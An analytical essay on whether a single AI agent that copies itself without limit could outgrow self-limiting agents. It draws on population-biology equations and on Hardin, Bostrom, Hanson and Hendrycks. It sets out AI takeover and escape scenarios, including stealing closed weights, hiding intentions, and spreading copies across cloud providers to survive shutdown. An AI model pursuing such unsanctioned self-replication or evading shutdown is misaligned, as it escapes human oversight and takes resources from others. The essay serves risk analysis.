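# Whether one unrestrained replicator can outgrow a population of self-limiting AI agents

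## The question and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, such as writing software or running an online shop. Anyone with the agent's files and a suitable computer can start another copy, including the agent itself if it can read its own files and has money to rent servers. Most agents that can copy themselves might limit how much they do so. The question is whether a single agent without that restraint could still outgrow the rest.

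Suppose a thousand agents each run a small business on rented servers and earn more than the servers cost. All but one stop at 100 copies each, whether because their designers set a cap, the agents agreed on one, or they have no use for more copies. The remaining agent puts all its spare income into new copies. It starts with 100 copies in a population of 100,000, or 0.1%. After ten doublings it has 102,400 copies and is the majority, even though the others still have their 99,900 copies and have lost no servers. These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out nearly everything that would decide the outcome in practice: how long a doubling takes, whether that many servers exist, and what the other agents do when they notice.

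A *replicator* makes copies of itself that can make further copies. Here it means an AI system that can start, and pay for, more instances of itself. Hintze's experiments with very small language models (*Self-Replicating Language Models*, 2026) counted only offspring that could themselves reproduce, since the others contribute nothing to later generations. An agent whose owner must approve every new server is not yet a replicator by this definition, even if its files are easy to copy. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) likewise models AI reproduction as controlled by humans, because humans still decide which programs get computing resources.

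A *lineage* is an original agent together with all copies descended from it. *Self-limiting agents*, or the restrained majority, keep their number or their resource use below what they could reach. A *defector*, a term from game theory, is an agent, with all its copies, that accepts no limit on its own expansion. A defector need not have broken an agreement, since there may never have been one. *Invasion*, a term from population biology, is the growth of a rare type in a population made up almost entirely of another type. A rare type can invade without becoming dominant, for example by leveling off at two percent of the population.

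### How copying differs from having children

Among humans, unequal reproduction changes a population slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a couple can have only about one child a year, and that the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Neither limit applies to AI systems or to uploads, which are software copies of particular human brains. Because a copy is identical to its original and doesn't need to mature, Bostrom thought such a population could double in days or less. The economist Robin Hanson had already pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that an upload's copy needs no upbringing or professional training and can start work at once.

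Duplicating a model's file is cheap, but running the duplicate takes chips and electricity, which remain scarce. Hanson argued that the population could grow at most as fast as factories could make new hardware, given funds to pay the factories, and concluded that the main limits would be economic and political. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that manufacturers can keep adding hardware for as long as its output pays for making it. The number of minds could then grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint binds, and population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. "Days or less" is therefore best read as the time the copying step takes, since a lineage that has to wait for a new data centre can double only as fast as the centre is built. Nobody has a firm estimate of how large such populations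 might get. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates possibly hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude.

Copying is also exact, which may matter more for this argument than its speed. Children resemble their parents only loosely, but a full copy of an agent carries over everything, including whatever in its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its standing instructions makes it stop at a hundred copies or keep going. Hintze concludes that a model that replicates by copying its weight file does not evolve, because selection has no variation to work on. This is true within one lineage, but if two lineages already differ in restraint, exact copying preserves the difference for as long as they both run, and the one that copies more becomes the larger.

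### From Hardin to Carlsmith

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, speaking at the centenary of his grandfather's *On the Origin of Species*, argued that voluntary restraint in breeding would remove itself from a population. The ecologist Garrett Hardin brought this argument to a much wider audience in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). The essay is best known for its example of herdsmen who ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the whole gain from adding an animal but shares the cost of overgrazing. Hardin presents the argument about restraint in a later section, "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating". Suppose a society asks people to have fewer children. Those who ignore the appeal have more children than those who heed it, and if their children take after them in this respect, their share of the population grows with each generation. Eventually no one is left who would heed the appeal, though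 Darwin thought this might take hundreds of generations.

The argument depends on offspring taking after their parents. Hardin said that the attitude need be hereditary only in the most general, formal sense, and that it could be passed on by upbringing as well as by genes. This assumption looks weak for humans, since children don't always adopt their parents' attitudes and those from large families often have small ones, but it holds for software that copies itself exactly.

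Hardin also allowed an exception. Nobody else needs to intervene when breeding too much brings its own punishment, as it does for birds that hatch more chicks than they can feed. He thought the welfare state had lifted that penalty from human families. A replicator that must pay its own server bills is like the birds, because its population shrinks if it makes more copies than their earnings can support. Hardin's remedy for humans was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", including an end to the freedom to breed. Whether the selection argument holds for programs is a separate question from whether that policy is repugnant.

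Hanson applied the argument to uploads, which are human minds run as software. He accepted that selection favours the fertile over enough generations, and cited the Hutterites, a religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. But he thought the process was too slow to matter for ordinary humans while the world changes so quickly. It would not be too slow for uploads, because they could reproduce as fast as the economy changes. If even a few kept making copies whenever a copy could earn a living, they could fill whole professions and drive down wages.

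Hanson, though, argues that selection would favour the lineages of uploads with the highest long-term return on all their investments, including new copies and new skills. Uploads that were too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground as a group, in wealth and in numbers. So, eventually, would uploads that copied themselves wildly because they liked having many copies around. This is awkward for the simple version of the scenario, because an agent that accepts no limit on its expansion is not necessarily a good investor and could go bankrupt before it takes over.

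Bostrom's 2004 paper comes closest to the present question. It had circulated as a draft in May 2001, and Hanson commented on it. Bostrom contrasts "eudaemonic" agents, which keep consciousness, play, friendship and other things that people value for their own sake, with agents that give these up for efficiency. He argues that if some agents choose the eudaemonic life while others maximize fitness, the maximizers prevail, even if they start as a minority. Preventing new maximizers from arising would not help if the original population already contained a few, because these would "proliferate and eventually dominate". Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

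Bostrom's claim is conditional. He stipulates that the efficient agents are fitter, says there is no strong reason for or against assuming this, and repeats in his conclusion that nobody knows whether the dystopian course is the default. Given the stipulation, it is nearly a truism that the fitter type prevails, and the harder task is to show which type is fitter. The agents that lose in his scenario also differ from self-limiting agents. They fall behind because they spend resources on music and socializing that their rivals spend on getting ahead. An agent could live like that and still copy itself freely, while a joyless agent could stop at a hundred copies. Self-limiting agents are more like Hanson's shy copiers.

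In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposed that engineers had solved the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and that human labour had become obsolete. Even then, he said, good values might be at a disadvantage against "locust-like" ones, which want only to grow, and he found the trade-offs between competition and control troubling. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the talk saw less danger, guessing that ignoring such agents would reduce the future's expected value by perhaps 20%. The commenter wanted serious countermeasures mainly for worlds in which space combat does not, or might not, favour the defender. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a workshop talk from December 2025, Beren Millidge discusses how human values might survive among many competing AIs.

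### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". In the usual biological case, which this report calls *dispossession*, the winners gradually obtain the losers' resources until the losers go extinct. In what this report calls *dilution*, the losers may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but they make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

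The 999 agents in the example suffered only dilution. Whether that is bad depends on what one wanted from the resources. Hanson told readers who would not care to be among the highly copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". He was fairly cheerful about this because he expected total wealth to rise enough that almost everyone could come out ahead. Bostrom called dilution a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents escape extinction, because the maximizers would take space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. He also doubted that the eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever against such competitors. That doubt is reasonable, since an agent with a thousandth of the world's wealth depends heavily on the owners of the rest to respect its property. But a difference in growth rates does not show that dilution leads to dispossession,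 which would take a separate argument about force, law or prices.

The distinction is easy to miss in formal work. Harris defines a lineage as "taking over" when its share of the population tends to one, and as "dying out" when its share tends to zero. A lineage can die out in this sense without losing a single member. For example, if a lineage stays at 99,900 copies while the total population grows forever, its share tends to zero. If the total supply of servers is fixed, the defector can dilute the others only until it has used up the unused servers. After that, it has to buy or seize the servers the others hold.

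### What has to hold for the defector to win

A single defector can end up with most of the resources only if three conditions hold at once. One is that its growth advantage, meaning its growth rate minus the majority's, lasts. In the example, the defector needs ten doublings to become the majority. If the cheap servers run out after five and it then grows no faster than the other agents, it has 3,200 copies and stays at about three percent of the total.

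The replicator also needs resources within reach. These can be resources that the majority leaves idle, newly built ones, or ones it can take from others. In Harris's model, humans set how much computing each program's descendants receive, and a lineage that receives none does not grow, whatever its design.

The argument also assumes that the other agents cannot respond effectively. In the example, the other 999 agents do nothing, which simplifies the arithmetic but is not very plausible. They might find the defector's copies and shut them down, or they might lift their own caps and grow just as fast. Opinions differ on how easy the copies would be to find. Hintze expects that covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because training, storing and running a model of that size is so expensive, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Hanson thought that covert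 copying might continue even under a world government that banned it, perhaps hidden by cryptography. Bostrom doubted that ecology is a good guide here, because advanced agents, unlike plants, could form an alliance against a more efficient rival. They might even be able to commit themselves to the alliance permanently and in a way that the others can verify.

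## How a difference in growth rate becomes dominance

A lone defector's prospects depend first on how fast it grows while it is still rare. The standard measure in biology comes from Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), who define the fitness of a new type in *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?* as its long-run growth rate in the environment created by the existing population, the residents. This is now usually called *invasion fitness*, and Lehmann (2016) uses it to determine whether a mutant that arises as a single copy will survive or die out. It is the change in the natural logarithm of the newcomers' number over a long period, divided by the length of that period. The newcomers multiply if the result is positive and die out if it is negative.

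The calculation is simple while newcomers are rare. Ten newcomers among 100,000 residents use too few resources to affect prices or crowding, so each one's prospects don't depend on how many others there are. The logarithms matter when conditions fluctuate. Suppose a lineage doubles in each of three good months, then loses nine tenths of its copies in a fourth, when server prices spike. Over the four months it multiplies by 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so its invasion fitness is negative even though it grew in three of them.

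The residents' own fitness, measured the same way, is zero if their population neither grows nor shrinks over the long run. In nature, this usually means they have crowded their environment until births only replace deaths. A newcomer then has to be better at something to spread. Metz and colleagues derive, for instance, that a mutant able to persist on less food can always invade a stable population limited by a single food source.

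Self-limiting agents hold steady for a different reason. They could grow but don't, so affordable servers and unserved customers remain in their environment. A defector therefore has positive invasion fitness even if it is no more capable than they are, and that fitness equals the growth rate the majority has given up. This is why one unrestrained agent looks so dangerous in theory. It also means that the majority could remove the defector's advantage by growing again, if it noticed in time.

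### The share equation

Suppose the defector's copies grow at a steady rate g and the majority's at a steady rate h. If they start at D₀ and M₀, their numbers after a time t are

D(t) = D₀ e^(gt) and M(t) = M₀ e^(ht).

Dividing one by the other leaves only the difference between the rates. Call that difference s, the growth advantage, and let x be the defector's share of the total. The ratio of defector to majority is then x/(1 − x), and

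x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] × e^(st),

where x₀ is the share at the start. The same relation in terms of the share's rate of change is dx/dt = s x(1 − x). Metz, in *How should we define fitness for general ecological scenarios?*, a set of lecture slides, derives this as the equation for the spread of a mutant that differs only slightly from the residents. Simulations of competing polymer chains in *Equilibrium and Competition in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) show the pattern too: when selection was strong enough, the logarithm of the ratio between two sequences rose along a nearly straight line.

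The ratio of the defector's population to everyone else's doubles every 0.693/s units of time, where s is the difference in their growth rates. A defector that starts at one part in a billion needs about 30 of these *relative doublings* to reach half the total, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. That takes 2.5 years at one relative doubling a month and 30 years at one a year. If the defector grows just one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, each relative doubling takes about 69 years, and reaching half takes about 2,070 years.

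| Starting share | Ratio doubles every month | Ratio doubles every year | Advantage of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10 months | 10 years | about 690 years |
| 1 in a million | 20 months | 20 years | about 1,380 years |
| 1 in a billion | 30 months | 30 years | about 2,070 years |

A defector that starts a thousand times smaller needs only ten more doublings to become dominant, but halving its growth advantage doubles the wait. It therefore matters less whether the defector begins with one copy or a thousand than whether its advantage is 1% or 100% a year. The right-hand column shows the kind of selection that Hanson thought too slow to matter for ordinary humans. Over two thousand years, almost any of the conditions behind that 1% advantage could change.

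The defector also looks negligible for most of its rise. Starting from one in a billion, it needs about 23 of its 30 doublings to reach 1%. From there it needs fewer than seven to reach half, and about as many again to reach 99%. At one doubling a month, it stays below 1% for nearly two years, then becomes the majority in under seven months.

A relative doubling takes as long as an ordinary one only when the majority has stopped growing. If the defector doubles every six months and the majority every seven, the ratio between them doubles only once every three and a half years, and the defector takes about 105 years to climb from one in a billion to half the population. By then each original defector copy would have about 10^63 descendants, more than the number of atoms in the Sun, so both populations would have run out of room long before. A small edge between two fast growers is therefore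 unlikely to decide the outcome by itself, because growth will stop first. Under the equation, the threat is greatest when the majority isn't growing, but even then the defector can reach half the population only by finding as many additional resources as the majority already uses.

### Early bad luck

These formulas treat the defector as a quantity that grows smoothly, but a single copy can't grow by 6% in a month. It either starts another copy or doesn't, and it may crash, run out of money or lose its server before starting any.

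Suppose that each copy starts new ones at a rate b and shuts down for good at a rate d, whatever happens to the other copies. Let q be the probability that a lineage founded by one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to the founder is a shutdown with probability d/(b + d), and that ends the lineage. With probability b/(b + d) it is a new copy. There are then two copies, and the lineage dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q². So

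q = (d + bq²)/(b + d).

This equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b. If b is no larger than d, extinction is certain. If b is larger, the probability of extinction is d/b for one founder and (d/b)^N for N founders. *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* gives this formula. In its simulations, cells divided with probability 0.5 and died with probability 0.01 in each time step, so a line founded by one cell died out only about 2% of the time.

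If copies start only 10% more often than they shut down, a single founder's lineage dies out 91% of the time. With ten founders, all the lineages die out 39% of the time, and with a hundred, this almost never happens. If copies start twice as often as they shut down, a single founder's lineage dies out half the time, and ten founders' lineages all die out about once in a thousand times.

The growth rate alone, b − d, doesn't determine these odds. A copy that starts 0.5 others a month and shuts down at a rate of 0.4 a month has the same expected growth as one with rates of 0.11 and 0.01, but its lineage dies out 80% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. So a defector that starts and loses many copies is much more likely to die out by chance than one that grows just as fast with less turnover.

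With the 10% edge, a replicator is unlikely to die out by accident once it has a few dozen copies. *Probability, parameters, and duration of immigration and extinction in microbial communities* treats a microbe's descendants like a gambler who plays until he is ruined or reaches a target. The chance that i individuals multiply to N before they die out is [1 − (d/b)^i]/[1 − (d/b)^N], or i/N if births and deaths are equally likely. With the same 10% edge, one copy has a 9% chance of reaching a hundred, which is almost exactly its chance of never dying out. If it reaches 30 copies, its remaining risk of dying out is 6%.

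Defectors may fail by chance, but this would protect the majority only if defections were rare. In the model behind *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, each of a small number of cells has the same independent chance p of founding a surviving lineage, and a culture grows if at least one succeeds. With an average of N cells, the probability of growth is 1 − e^(−Np). Applied to 33 separate defections with p = 9%, the formula gives about a 95% chance that at least one takes hold.

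These calculations assume that each copy replicates and dies independently, which suits bacteria better than software. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, which models antibiotic treatment, multiplies the extinction chances of separate cell lineages on that basis. But ten copies of one agent may share a cloud provider, a bank account and a faulty line of code. If one closed account shuts down all ten, they are hardly safer than one, and the risk of extinction is well above (d/b)^10. A defector could reduce that risk by spreading its copies over many providers, though this would take some money and effort.

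The same formula gives some hope for removing defectors. In *Antibiotic-induced population fluctuations and stochastic clearance of bacteria*, higher drug doses made small bacterial populations die out more often, probably because the cells died faster. Raising d makes extinction more likely even while b is still larger, so a treatment or policy too weak to stop growth on average can still eliminate many lineages at the start.

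### When growth slows down with size

The share equation assumes that a lineage's growth rate stays the same however large it becomes. A more general model is dN/dt = kN^p, where N is the lineage's size and k measures how efficiently it copies. Growth is exponential when p = 1, but when p is below 1, each additional copy adds less to growth than the one before.

Growth can be slower than exponential when replicators inside a cluster have no room to copy themselves. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, simulated molecules that help copy one another on a grid. When the molecules copied quickly, they formed a dense cluster, and only those at its edge had empty sites beside them. The total then grew roughly as the square of time on a flat grid and as the cube in three dimensions. An agent's growth might also slow if its copies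 compete for the same customers, though for a different reason.

If p = 1/2, a single copy that doubles in the first month would need about 6,400 years to multiply a billionfold, whereas an exponential grower that also doubles in the first month would need two and a half years. The slow lineage does eventually overtake a majority that never grows, but the long delay makes this much less threatening.

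The outcome also changes if both sides grow by such a law in a shared space. Kamimura and Kaneko show that a rare type can then always invade, but neither type can exclude the other. The two settle at a ratio of (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1 − p)). With p = 1/2, a defector that copies twice as efficiently as the majority levels off at four fifths of the total.

Exponential growth doesn't guarantee survival. In *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, Sakref and Rivoire (2023) modelled molecules that catalyse their own production from one shared supply. They found that a type with slowing growth can exclude an exponential type, while the reverse is impossible in their basic model. The slowing type grows very efficiently when scarce, and once established it can hold the supply below the level the exponential type needs to sustain itself. In one example, the exponential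 type needs a supply above 1 to survive alone, but above 5 to establish itself beside a slowing type with twice its rate constant.

Sakref and Rivoire point out one limitation of their result. Growth that later slows is usually exponential at very low numbers, so the slowing type can die out after all. A different limitation matters more for AI agents, because the resident keeps the newcomer out by using up the supply, and self-limiting agents by definition leave part of it unused.

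### When growth speeds up with size

If p is above 1, a larger lineage grows proportionally faster than a smaller one. Tom Davidson examines this possibility for whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He expects it because artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can take over both mental and physical work, would let an economy turn its output into more labour, and that labour into more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

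His curves follow the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size. It is the solution for p = 2, and the growth rate at any moment is k times the current size. The first doubling takes 1/(2kY₀), the next takes half as long, and so on, until the formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(kY₀). No real economy can do that, so the formula can only describe a stretch of growth before some limit intervenes. The evidence from chemistry is thin too. According to Sakref and Rivoire, nobody had yet demonstrated such growth experimentally in self-copying molecules.

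Under this law, a small defector is at a disadvantage if the majority also grows. Suppose the majority starts at 1,000 units and the defector at 1, both have the same k, and the majority doubles in the first year. After 1.9 years, the majority has reached 20,000, while the defector has grown by about a tenth of a percent. The defector's share has fallen from one in a thousand to one in twenty thousand.

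A head start in time can have the same effect, even between rivals of similar size. A footnote in the LessWrong forum copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes two countries on the same accelerating growth path, one 50% larger than the other. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead as growth accelerates. Once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times larger.

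A smaller party can't easily win by being more efficient. A type that is already dominant can keep out a rare one even if the rare one has the higher k, a result Kamimura and Kaneko call "survival of the first". According to *The monetary growth order* (2012), which applies the same growth laws to money, the winner is the competitor with the largest product of efficiency and starting amount. A defector with a thousandth of the majority's resources would have to be more than a thousand times as efficient to win.

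If the majority stops growing at 1,000 units, the defector keeps accelerating and eventually overtakes it. On the same figures, this takes about 1,998 years, including 1,000 for the first doubling. A majority that has stopped growing can therefore be overtaken under accelerating growth, as it can under exponential growth, but the acceleration helps the defector only once it is already large.

This only weakly protects self-limiting agents, though, because the formula makes each party's growth depend only on its own size, as if it were a closed economy. A defector that rents servers and sells services to everyone else draws on the whole economy's growth. Davidson thinks his argument still holds when countries trade, if the leading country or bloc starts with more than half of world output. He finds the objection that laggards can copy the leader's technology fairly convincing.

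### A company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. In this scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which gives it nearly all of the world's mental labour, but it still lacks factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. That is far too much to buy, so the company has to build its own before a rival develops equally good AI.

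He assumes, generously in his view, that the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. Nine doublings, one a month, would bring it to $512 trillion. The calculation holds the rest of the world's capital constant at $400 trillion, but this makes little difference. If that capital doubled once a year, the company would need only about 0.4 of a doubling more.

Davidson bets against the company because he expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives. At that pace, $1 trillion becomes about $1.7 trillion in nine months. The deadline matters because if the rest of the world still owns more machines once it has equally good AI, it also builds more in the next doubling, learns more from building them, and pulls further ahead.

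Davidson later corrected his starting point after a commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* asked why he used the doubling time just after AGI, even though AI might keep improving quickly. The commenter added that even a first doubling of about 2.4 months would be enough if production sped up twofold with every three doublings. Davidson agreed that he should start from the end of the "software intelligence explosion", a hypothetical period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. By then, the company would have more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

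The correction made him less confident, but he stayed on the same side of the bet. He thought the most plausible scenarios involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots whose doubling time starts at about a month and then shortens. Going from $250 billion to $400 trillion takes between ten and eleven doublings, so even these figures require an average doubling time of about 17 days over the six months.

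The company is a much stronger contender than the defector in the thousand-agent example. It starts with one part in 400 of the world's capital and better AI than anyone else. A defector with $1 million of capital would need almost 29 doublings to match $400 trillion, which would take about two years and five months at the company's hoped-for pace, and it would have no technological lead during that time. The case is good evidence that doubling times for machines and factories, which are much longer than the time it takes to copy a file, would determine who wins a contest over the whole economy. It is weaker evidence about a contest over existing servers, because a defector can rent those without building anything.

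### What the equations assume

All these formulas convert an assumed growth advantage, s, into a date, but they can't show whether an actual AI system would have a positive s.

They also need some conditions that Metz's encyclopedia article *Fitness* (2008) lists for a general definition of invasion fitness: clonal reproduction, well-mixed local environments, large populations and rare mutations. A copied program meets the first condition better than most organisms do. Good mixing is more doubtful. A defector confined to one cloud provider may grow quickly there and never reach the others, in which case its share of that provider's servers would be a poor guide to its share of the world's.

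Invasion fitness also describes only the start of the process, while the newcomer is too rare to change its environment. As it spreads, it may push up server prices or flood the markets it sells to. Metz and colleagues therefore add a second condition for replacement, that the old residents have negative fitness in the environment the newcomer creates once it is common. If each type can invade when rare, the two may coexist, and a self-limiting agent with loyal customers and paid-off hardware could easily invade when rare. The definition also assumes an environment without a lasting trend, but AI agents face a strong one as companies build more data centres and release better models. For these agents, s is therefore better understood as an average over the next few years than as a permanent property.

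Finally, the formulas leave out how the other agents respond. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a forum post about competition that destroys shared values, shows how much can depend on those responses. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The post assumes a large population whose members meet in random pairs and reproduce in proportion to their earnings. One defector is then enough to start a decline that ends with no cooperators left. In the comments, the author accepts that memory of past games or spatial structure can prevent this.

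A defector can lose its growth advantage when other agents remember who has defected against them. In a standard set of payoffs, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. In single encounters, a rare defector earns 5 where the others earn 3, so its growth advantage s is positive. If each pair instead meets ten times, and cooperators stop cooperating with anyone who has defected against them, the defector earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14, while two cooperators earn 30 each. Its s is now negative, and under the same share equation it dies out. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent that copies itself onto idle servers takes nothing from a partner who could refuse to deal with it. The other agents would have to withhold something else it needs, such as payments, hosting or customers.

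## Where a defector could come from, and how fast it could copy

To use the share equation, we need an initial defector and the rate at which its copies multiply. A defector could arise because a copy went wrong, an agent's values changed while it was running, or a person released an unrestrained agent on purpose. It could also have been there from the beginning and never accepted a limit.

### Errors in copying

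Copying errors are the easiest of these to prevent. Bostrom argues that error-correcting codes and cryptography could make them negligibly rare. An upload could compare each copy with the original several times before running it. Designers could also encrypt a replicator's control system so that almost any random change would destroy it rather than alter it.

Ordinary software already comes close to this. A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file, and it almost always changes if even one bit of the file does. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 10^77 of still matching. Cells also copy DNA accurately, but much less so. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite an error rate of up to one in ten billion for each letter of DNA, even after repairs.

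An error that did slip through would probably do nothing or break the agent. To create a defector, it would have to remove the limit but leave the agent's ability to earn money and copy itself intact. The weak spot may be the agent's standing instructions rather than its weights. If the limit is one line in those instructions, a copy that starts up with an incomplete instruction file can work normally without any limit, and a check that covers only the weights would miss it.

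### Changes after copying

An exact copy of an agent can still change once it is running. Bostrom lists several ways even a careful population could produce an expander. Minds that share or recombine modules may behave in ways nobody predicted from the parts. New abilities can interact with old ones. An individual can also change by growing up, learning, or picking up ideas from others. A society could try to prevent all this by banning enhancement, experimentation and social reorganization, but Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself.

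AI agents can change in similar ways. An owner may give an agent long-term memory, connect it to new tools, or replace its underlying model with the next release. After a replacement, the agent combines old instructions with new weights, and its owner may not have tested whether it still stops at a hundred copies.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before modifying itself, an upload would give a trusted agent, perhaps an unmodified copy of itself, the power to reverse the change within a set period. Software agents could do this easily, since storing an old version takes few resources. But the trusted agent would have to recognize the change in time, and reversing it in one copy would not affect others already running elsewhere.

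A tiny risk per agent adds up in a large population. If each of the 100,000 copies in the opening example independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing its restraint, the probability that at least one does so is about 10% in one year and 63% in ten. Real copies would share updates and suppliers, so their failures would probably come in clusters. Years might pass without a failure, and then one faulty update could turn a hundred copies into defectors at once, a large enough group that it would rarely die out by chance.

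### People who want an expander

A defector can arise without any malfunction if a person wants an agent to expand. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into these models, and developers can't fix weaknesses in copies that other people already have. The best open models are also only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to the same report. So if one company builds restraint into its own product, that doesn't guarantee that every comparable system will have it a year later.

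Someone could launch a defector without wanting a takeover. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), outside experts told Live Science that they worried less about an AI running wild on its own than about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. A criminal who keeps control of the agents may stop them once the job is done, but one who wants as much income as possible may leave them running.

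An agent that never accepted a limit could also have a respectable owner. Suppose most firms in an industry agree to cap their agents, but one never joins because it sees no reason to turn down profitable work. Its agent is a defector even though it breaks no promise and has no fault in its code.

Bostrom thinks prevention alone cannot handle this case. He assumes that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and give up leisure to get ahead. To keep out all expanders, a society would have to remove these people from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do that. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, such as through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

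Prevention fails if even one agent starts to expand without restraint. That doesn't settle what the other agents can do once one has started.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

So far the defector has been an exception, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects such agents to become the norm. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies build many different agents, base new versions on old ones or imitate their rivals, and deploy some designs far more widely than others.

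Hendrycks argues that selection would favour selfish AI agents, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. They may act alike most of the time, but when breaking the law would pay and nobody would notice, only the second agent has that option. If it earns more, its owner will run more of it and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, since others would build less altruistic agents that outcompete it. He also expects the change to be fast, since AI generations can be very short.

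The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, helps to show where critics disagree. If offspring are exact copies, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Here z is some trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. If z measures restraint, average restraint falls when restrained agents tend to leave fewer successors than others and rises when they tend to leave more. Lewontin's conditions don't determine which will happen.

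Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three conditions, but argue that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which animals reproduce. Many breeds still became meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which models to train, release and retire.

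Competition between companies might weaken that control. Hendrycks expects firms to hand over more decisions to whichever agents work best, even if those agents are less safe. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because engineers can list the ways a reactor fails but not all the ways a general-purpose AI system can, and because the system's designers don't fully understand it. But they point out that breeders selected animals successfully for centuries without understanding genes.

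An agent that understands what its developers want might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that such an agent must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain how selfishness arose. Selection could produce selfishness gradually only if each of many generations became slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and reacting. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about a lone defector, because one agent that hid its intentions would be enough, however it came by them. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave such cases aside.

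Boudry and Friederich have a better argument than Hendrycks about what the typical AI system will be like, as long as people choose which systems run. But they point out that even domesticated systems can be dangerous, since an army could deliberately select them for lethality. A defector also need not be typical. Boudry and Friederich agree that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, the result could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears. They add that intelligent systems might then plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, but planning would hardly slow a lineage that aimed to expand.

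### What another copy needs

A new copy needs the model's weights, a computer that can run them, money to pay for the computer, and some way to keep running. It also needs a *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools, and a set of instructions.

An agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights. One built on a closed model usually can't, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the agent only sends requests to them. It could still multiply by opening more accounts, but the developer could cut off all its copies at once. To run independently of the developer, it would have to steal the weights.

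Running a copy requires more powerful hardware than a home computer, but nothing exotic. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) describes experiments in which the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, which are high-end AI chips, while smaller models ran on a single older A100. Transferring 100 gigabytes of files at one gigabit per second takes only a little over 13 minutes.

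A replicator must also keep its copies running. Server rent is due every month, a provider may ask for proof of identity, and the owner of a hijacked machine may reinstall its software.

### From surplus to growth rate

For an agent that pays its way, the growth rate follows from its accounts. Let u be the surplus that each copy earns per month after its running costs, and let c be the cost of starting another, including any deposit and the expense of finding its first customers. N copies together earn uN a month. If they spend all of it on new copies, they can start uN/c of them, so each copy starts u/c others per month on average. If copies also shut down at a monthly rate d, the lineage grows at

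g = u/c − d,

and doubles every 0.693/g months as long as g is positive.

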